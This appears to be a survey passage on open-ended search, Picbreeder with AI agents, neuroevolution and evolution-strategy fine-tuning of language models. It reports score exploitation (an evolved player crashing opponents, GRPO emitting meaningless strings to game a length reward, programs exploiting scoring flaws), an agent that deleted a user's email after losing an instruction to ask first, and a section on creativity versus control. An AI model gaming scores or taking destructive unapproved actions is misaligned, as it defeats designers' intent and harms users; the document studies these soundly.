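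The definitions differ on AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human Go players. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended within its narrow domain, since it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. But AlphaGo was trained to win throughout, so it's hard to call its search divergent in Stanley's sense. Their definition concerns a system's output, while his also concerns how the system searches.

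### Picbreeder without people

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its visitors with AI models that can interpret images, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, an agent started from a published picture or from scratch, chose parents for 20 generations without being told what to make, and published one result. The researchers ran each experiment for 2,000 sessions and repeated it six times. They measured how well the archive covered a list of 1,824 common objects and how much the pictures varied in appearance and in meaning, judging meaning by captions that Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote.

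| Who chose the pictures | Common objects | Visual variety | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Agents, standard setup | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

In the standard setup, the agents made more recognizable pictures than random choice did, but hardly more varied ones. They kept returning to the same parents and published dozens of near-copies. They got from an abstract bird to a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, in smaller steps than humans took on their route through the frog.

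Replacing a quarter of the agents' selections with random ones increased variety but made the pictures less sharp. A little memory helped, since agents that saw only the current pictures often published duplicates. Agents that could see ten earlier steps did worse than those that saw one, and several runs filled up with pictures of soda cans. Giving the agents different personalities increased variety the most. With only ten personalities, however, each kept to its own kind of picture, and one looking for the red of terracotta clay produced a large set of plain red squares.

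The agents were not as close to people as the bottom two rows suggest. Between 10 and 20 percent of the pictures in the archives with many personalities were noisy patterns that nobody could interpret. Earle and colleagues suspect that these worked like adversarial images, which cause a model to detect things that aren't there. That would inflate the variety of the captions. The results also apply only to the models tested. A newer model may not do better, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

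### The same picture from two different networks

Picbreeder also led Stanley, Clune and Lehman to make a claim about how goals affect a network's internal structure. With Akarsh Kumar of MIT, they took a picture of a skull that visitors had bred and trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same picture. The two outputs look identical. Because a CPPN calculates a value for every point of the picture, each neuron's activity can also be displayed as an image, and these images differ sharply between the two networks.

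In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Changing a single weight can open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation". It's fractured because the network stores one idea, such as the shape of a side of the face, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be separate change together.

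They hypothesize that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such networks, including large language models, and that this harms creativity and further learning. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese.

The evidence for the difference between the two skulls is strong. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in two other pictures, and it remained when they varied the weights in random directions, so it isn't an artifact of examining neurons one at a time. The cause is much less clear, because the bred network grew from a small one, by mutation, under human selection and without a target, and the trained network differed in all of these respects. Evolving the skull with NEAT towards a fixed target would separate some of these possible causes,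 but that kind of search fails to reach Picbreeder's pictures.

Replacing Picbreeder's human users with agents, while keeping the rest of the system, helps a little in testing the role of human taste. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) reports that a skull bred by agents changed more smoothly than the trained one when its network was disturbed, but its features were less cleanly separated than those of the human-bred skull. Human taste is therefore not the whole explanation. For language models, the hypothesis is based on analogy and on errors like GPT-3's, which could have other causes.

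### Misleading goals and exploited scores

In the maze, the goal of reaching the exit misleads the search. Distance accurately measures how near the robot is to the exit, but reducing it leads the robot into a dead end. An exploited score is a different failure, in which the search scores very well without doing what the designer wanted.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), includes a case from Miikkulainen's 1997 graduate AI class at Austin, in which students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry used a network evolved by a method based on Moriarty's SANE, and its move encoding let it choose squares extremely far away. The network evolved to make such moves, which won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of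 memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

This search won more and more, so the goal of winning was not leading it into a dead end. Lehman and colleagues classify the story as "unintended debugging" rather than as a case of a badly designed score, because the fault was in the opponents' software. Novelty search would be a poor remedy, since crashing an opponent is also a new behavior. A quality-diversity algorithm would keep the player that crashes its opponents as the best in its cell. Ignoring the goal can help a search escape a dead end, but it does not prevent the search from breaking unwritten rules.

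### Creativity and control

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that open-ended search makes this problem harder because the designer's influence is so indirect. They distinguish between what the designer hopes for, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents want. For example, biological evolution rewards survival and reproduction, but people want food, sex and much else, and they use birth control.

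AI safety researchers usually treat such gaps as failures. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that most of what people value, from art to justice, exists because humans don't devote themselves to reproduction. An open-ended search might produce something good for the same reason, so they see a basic tension between creativity and control. Humans are also an example of lost control, since evolution selected them for reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and mainly propose experiments. One is to stop a search partway, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers to see how far they diverge. Another is to test whether a search can find a set of wanted solutions without ever producing an unwanted one.

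Hughes and colleagues see less of a conflict. By their definition, a system stops being open-ended when people can no longer understand what it makes, because they can't learn from it. Keeping the output understandable is therefore part of the aim. This helps with oversight, but people can understand a discovery that is still dangerous.

In the most recent and more cautious reply, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue that a safety test can't show that a constantly changing system will remain safe, because its later products will be unlike those tested. They also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety worsens the third. They recommend continuous testing, limits on how much may change at each step, and audits of capable systems, with more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics.

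The point about testing is sound, though unpredictable products aren't necessarily more harmful. The evidence for the triangle is weaker. One of their main examples is an agent built with the OpenClaw software, which deleted a user's email after it lost an earlier instruction to ask first. The agent was doing an assigned task, so the incident is evidence about long-running agents in general and has little to do with the search for novelty.

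### Stanley's team at Lila Sciences

Stanley began building an open-endedness team at Lila in 2025. By September 2026 it had nine members, including his former doctoral students Lehman and David D'Ambrosio. Some of their work combines language models with open-ended search. Joel Simon, for example, is designing software that records the ideas a model has already suggested and prompts the model for different ones.

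Lila also has automated laboratories, where it is looking for new mRNA medicines and for quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics. The company describes these projects without giving results. Experiments there can show whether a new idea works, which partly solves the problem of useless novelty, but they can't show which working ideas will lead to further discoveries. The team planned to release a set of papers in fall 2026, and a white paper on how to generate ideas, how to judge which are interesting, how models represent them, and how to automate the whole cycle of hypothesis and experiment.

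## Evolution with deep networks and language models

In 2017, many researchers doubted that evolution could train the large networks used in reinforcement learning to play video games from the screen image. Two teams tested this that year, one at OpenAI and one at Uber AI Labs that included Stanley and Lehman.

### OpenAI's evolution strategy

At OpenAI, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a method that keeps a single network instead of a varied population. In each round, the program makes n copies of the network, adds random noise to the weights of each copy and lets each one attempt the task. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that went with high scores:

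θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σᵢ Fᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the list of weights, εᵢ is the noise for copy i, σ sets how strong the noise is, Fᵢ is the copy's score and α is the step size. In a hypothetical example with one weight, θ = 2, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.1:

| Noise ε | Weight tested | Score F | F × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.5 | 6 | 6 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 4 | −4 |
| +2 | 3.0 | 7 | 14 |
| −2 | 1.0 | 3 | −6 |

The last column adds up to 10. Dividing by nσ = 2 gives 5, and multiplying by α gives 0.5, so the weight moves from 2 to 2.5. The program discards the four copies and starts the next round from 2.5. On average, the method moves the weights up the gradient of a slightly blurred version of the score, without using backpropagation.

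The method's main attraction was that it could easily run on many machines at once. Computers that share the same random seeds can recreate each other's noise, so each one only has to send its score. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with 11 hours on a single 18-core machine. On 51 Atari games, training took about an hour per game on 720 cores. The method's final scores were better than those of A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method, on 23 games and worse on 28.

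The evolution strategy used about three times as many game frames as A3C but a similar amount of computation, because it skips backpropagation. On the hardest robot tasks, it needed up to eight times as much simulated experience as TRPO, another reinforcement learning method. Its advantage was therefore its speed when run on enough processors.

None of the OpenAI paper's five authors was Miikkulainen's student. They trace evolution strategies to Ingo Rechenberg's work in the 1970s, and their own version to the "natural evolution strategies" of Daan Wierstra and others. They also cite work with Austin connections: an Atari study by Matthew Hausknecht, Lehman, Miikkulainen and Peter Stone; several papers that Gomez co-wrote; and HyperNEAT, whose Atari scores they compare with their own.

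### Uber's genetic algorithm

In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Such, Madhavan and colleagues, including Lehman, Stanley and Clune, tested whether evolution could work at this scale without estimating a gradient. They used a very simple genetic algorithm with no crossover. It kept a population of 1,000 networks, copied parents picked at random from the best of them, and added random noise to every weight of each copy. The best network survived unchanged. Each network had more than four million weights, but the program could store it in a few thousand bytes as the list of random seeds used to generate its mutations.

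The algorithm was tested on 13 Atari games and beat A3C, OpenAI's evolution strategy and the reinforcement learning method DQN on six each. Training took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, compared with seven to ten days for DQN. The comparison was uneven, since DQN learned from a fifth as many frames, and the team had picked nine of the games because the evolution strategy did especially well or badly on them. On the walking humanoid, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy and did slightly worse.

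As a control, the team generated random networks, with no selection or inheritance, and kept the best. This random search beat DQN on three games, the evolution strategy on three and A3C on six. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, it found a network in under an hour that scored 3,620, while DQN averaged 797. The genetic algorithm did at least as well as random search on every game and significantly better on nine, so selection contributed. But because random search sometimes beat well-known methods too, beating them on these games is weak evidence for evolution.

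Such and colleagues also ran novelty search with networks of this size, on a maze given to the network as an overhead image. Novelty search reached the goal, while the same genetic algorithm got stuck when rewarded for getting closer to the goal, as did the evolution strategy and two reinforcement learning methods. This experiment directly continues Lehman and Stanley's earlier research, so it is good evidence of their influence at Uber.

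### Evolving the design and training the weights

Gradient descent is still better than evolution at training networks when the right answers are known, as in labeling images. Miikkulainen, Liang, Meyerson, Rawal and colleagues therefore used it to train the weights and used evolution to design the network. Their method, CoDeepNEAT, first appeared in *Evolving Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

CoDeepNEAT adapts NEAT so that a gene describes a whole layer of neurons. It evolves two populations, modules and blueprints. A module is a small network of a few layers, and a blueprint is a plan whose nodes each point to a species of modules. If a blueprint has three nodes in a row that point to species A, B and A, the program inserts modules from those species to build a deep network with a repeated part. Many successful hand-designed networks also have repeated parts.

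The program trains each assembled network by gradient descent and then scores it on data not used in training, as *Evolutionary Neural AutoML for Deep Learning* (2019) describes. A module's fitness is the average score of all the networks that contain it. If three networks contain a module and score 90, 80 and 70 percent, its fitness is 80 percent, so being combined with one bad module doesn't eliminate it. *Evolving Deep Neural Networks* explicitly connects the method to earlier work in Austin, naming a later version of Moriarty's SANE as the main inspiration and also crediting ESP and CoSyNE.

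The three former students extended the idea in different ways. Rawal evolved the internal wiring of the memory units in recurrent networks. *Evolutionary Architecture Search For Deep Multitask Networks* (2018), by Liang, Meyerson and Miikkulainen, combined CoDeepNEAT with Meyerson's work on sharing modules between tasks. Liang later made the search faster. Training times vary, so a program that waits for every network leaves many computers idle. The method in *Asynchronous Evolution of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2023) resumes breeding as soon as a set number of networks have finished.

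According to the 2018 paper, networks designed by CoDeepNEAT outperformed popular hand-designed ones at classifying and captioning images, but this doesn't show that evolution was needed to find them. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method of designing networks automatically, on two standard benchmarks. One likely reason is that researchers restrict the search to parts they already know to work, so even a random combination is often good. Li and Talwalkar didn't test CoDeepNEAT, but their result means it should have to beat random designs given the same training time.

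### Language models as the source of variation

Evolving computer programs is hard because a random change usually breaks a program. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Stanley and four colleagues on OpenAI's open-endedness team replaced random changes with edits by a language model. The model had learned from records of how programmers revise code, so its mutations resembled changes a person might make. Combined with MAP-Elites, it produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that each built a simulated walking robot. The team then used these programs to train another model to design a walker for a given terrain.

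Meyerson, Lehman and others did something similar for crossover in *Language Model Crossover* (2023). Their program lists several parents in a prompt and uses the model's continuation of the list as the offspring. Given the phrases "a red fox in snow" and "an old barn at dusk", a model might write "a fox beside a snowy barn", whereas splicing the texts at random points would mostly produce nonsense. The method worked on bit strings, sentences, equations, image prompts and Python code, and took only a few lines of code to implement.

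Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, follows the same general plan. A language model alters some of the better programs in a population and an evaluator scores the results, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes. The paper also reports new constructions that AlphaEvolve found for a range of mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve closely resembles the OpenAI work, but that doesn't prove influence, since other researchers could have thought of using a model that writes code as a mutation operator. The link to quality-diversity is clearer, because AlphaEvolve manages its population with techniques such as MAP-Elites, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

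Random sampling is a strong baseline here too. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. Researchers usually give each method the same number of candidate programs, but an evolutionary candidate uses more tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) because the prompt also includes its parent programs. Evolution had therefore been getting about six times as many tokens as random sampling. With equal numbers of tokens, and without programs that exploited flaws in the scoring, evolution led by 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the same task, it led by 23 to 28 percent.

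### Fine-tuning language models

The methods above leave the language model unchanged. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the OpenAI evolution strategy to the model's weights. The team at Cognizant AI Lab, which included Meyerson and Miikkulainen, wanted an alternative to reinforcement learning for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained model to a task.

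In GRPO, the usual method, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and backpropagation makes the wording of the better answers more likely. GRPO gets its variety from random choices of words. The evolution strategy instead adds noise to the weights, and each altered copy always chooses its most likely next word. This method needs only the final score and doesn't have to store gradients, which take up a lot of memory.

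Qiu and colleagues changed every weight in models with up to 14 billion weights. They needed only 30 copies of the model per round, even for models with billions of weights, while earlier evolution strategies had used 10,000 or more on networks a thousandth of the size. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The table compares their method's accuracy, in percent, with that of the best of five reinforcement learning setups for each model.

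| Model | Before | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy had the best result in every row of the table with the same settings throughout, while the team tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model. On standard mathematics tests, it was only competitive with the best published reinforcement learning models. It also raised a 3-billion-weight model's accuracy on Sudoku from 2.5 to 69.5 percent, but there was no reinforcement learning result for comparison.

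Qiu and colleagues call this the first successful use of an evolution strategy on all the weights of a model this large. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as success and as an evolution strategy. In 2023, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of large language models with MeZO, which estimates a gradient from pairs of opposite random changes and is mathematically the same as an evolution strategy with mirrored noise. Qiu and colleagues discuss MeZO and note that it performed no better than other methods.

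They also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to exploiting a score. When they rewarded short answers, GRPO sometimes produced brief strings of meaningless symbols unless they penalized it for straying from the original model. The evolution strategy never did, even without a penalty. They attribute this to its rewarding a whole neighborhood of weights, since an exploit that works for one set of weights rarely works for those around it. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task, and the tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents shows that evolution can exploit a score very well.

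### Replications

The first critical replication, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite ranking. It compared the two methods on four tasks with two small models, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Most gaps were four points or less, but on Countdown with the smallest Llama model, GRPO reached 37.6 percent while the evolution strategy reached 15.2 percent.

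Qiu and colleagues had reported 16.8 percent for the evolution strategy with that model, so the two teams' results for it roughly agree. Their results differ for reinforcement learning, which reached only 14.9 percent in the original study. At least in this case, the evolution strategy seems to have scored higher because the reinforcement learning baseline was weak.

Another independent test favored the evolution strategy. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on each of four tasks. The evolution strategy was ahead of GRPO on three tasks after 100 rounds and on all four after 300, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Neither method is generally better at getting a single answer right, and the result depends on the model, the task and the tuning.

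### Forgetting and the random walk

Abdi and colleagues also found that a model trained with the evolution strategy lost earlier skills. Its Countdown score stopped improving after about 200 rounds, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, kept falling and ended about 10 percent below its best. The HellaSwag accuracy of a model trained with GRPO stayed stable.

Hoy and colleagues worked out a likely cause. Most directions in which the weights can move barely affect the task. Along those directions the scores contain no useful information, so each update is just an average of random noise, and over many rounds the weights drift in a random walk. With d weights, T rounds and N copies per round, the expected squared distance is:

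‖Δθ‖² ≈ α²dT/N

For their model, d was about 4 billion, α was 0.00075 and N was 30. The formula gives a distance of √7,500, or about 87, after 100 rounds and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, so almost all of the movement was noise. GRPO's weights had moved by only 1.8.

After training on the four tasks in turn, the model trained with the evolution strategy fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the one trained with GRPO rose to 78.3. But on a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also found weight changes more than 40 times as large as GRPO's, but little general loss of performance on tasks outside the training. They suspect that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its 200 training examples.

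One remedy is to increase N, which reduces drift according to the formula. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) reports that accuracy on earlier tasks fell by about five points on average with 30 copies and hardly at all with 256. Using 256 copies takes more than eight times as many evaluations, so the company's researchers also tried pulling the weights slightly back towards their original values after every update. With 30 copies, this nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy and added only 1 to 2 percent to the running time.

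Even with this correction, the weights moved much further than under GRPO, so distance alone doesn't cause forgetting. Cognizant also found that the loss is often temporary. In one run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by eight points over 300 rounds and later recovered, though stopping at round 300 would have left the model with the loss. The correction is promising, and an independent team's theory supports it, but the evidence that it works comes from the company that developed it.

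### One good answer or many

Evolution strategies have their most consistent advantage when a model may try a problem several times. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose one model always solves problem A and never solves problem B, while another solves each 40 percent of the time. On a single try, the first model averages 50 percent and the second 40 percent. With 16 tries, the first still averages 50 percent, but the second averages almost 100 percent.

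GRPO tends to push a model towards the first pattern, because it concentrates probability on answers that already succeed. Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation and trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on school mathematics. Averaged over six benchmarks, the results in percent were:

| Model | One try | 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 44.1 | 78.6 |
| GRPO | 47.1 | 77.0 |
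| Evolution strategy | 45.9 | 80.4 |

Their other models showed the same ranking of the two methods, though usually with smaller gaps. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the evolution strategy's single-try average was slightly below the untrained model's.

Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant found the same advantage over several tries in models with up to 32 billion weights (*Beyond the Best Guess*, 2026). On school mathematics, the evolution strategy usually beat reinforcement learning from the third try onwards. Because Ba's team works outside Cognizant, this finding has better support than the original claim about Countdown. The advantage matters most where a program can check the answers, as with code or formal proofs, because otherwise someone has to pick the correct one out of the 32.

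### Cost and the role of chance

Testing many altered copies of a large model is slow, partly because each copy needs a new random number for every weight. EGGROLL, the method in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), generates the random changes to a table of weights by multiplying two much smaller tables of random numbers. In the simplest case, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each copy can vary only in a very restricted way, but the combined update from many copies can still change the weights in any direction.

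In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated, using a simplified model of the score, that the shortcut adds only about 0.1 percent to the sampling error at this size. They also halved the number of tests per random change. With equal running time, their version beat EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and never did significantly worse. In *DART-ES*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their evolution strategy, which gives more weight to problems of suitable difficulty, needs less time and memory than GRPO, even when GRPO trains only a small set of added weights. The claim that evolution strategies can use few computing resources therefore no longer depends on Cognizant alone, though it holds for particular implementations.

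Surprisingly, 30 copies are enough to search billions of weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) offers an explanation: large pretrained models are surrounded by slightly different versions that do better at particular tasks, and these become more common as models grow. Consistent with this, Ba and colleagues found that 16 copies did almost as well as 64 for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, but not for one with 0.5 billion.

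If good versions are that common, a program might find them without evolution. *Neural Thickets* reports that guessing random changes and keeping the best is an effective way to fine-tune current models, and that combining the answers from several good guesses works even better. As with Atari, a fair test of an evolution strategy should therefore compare its hundreds of rounds with the same number of independent guesses.
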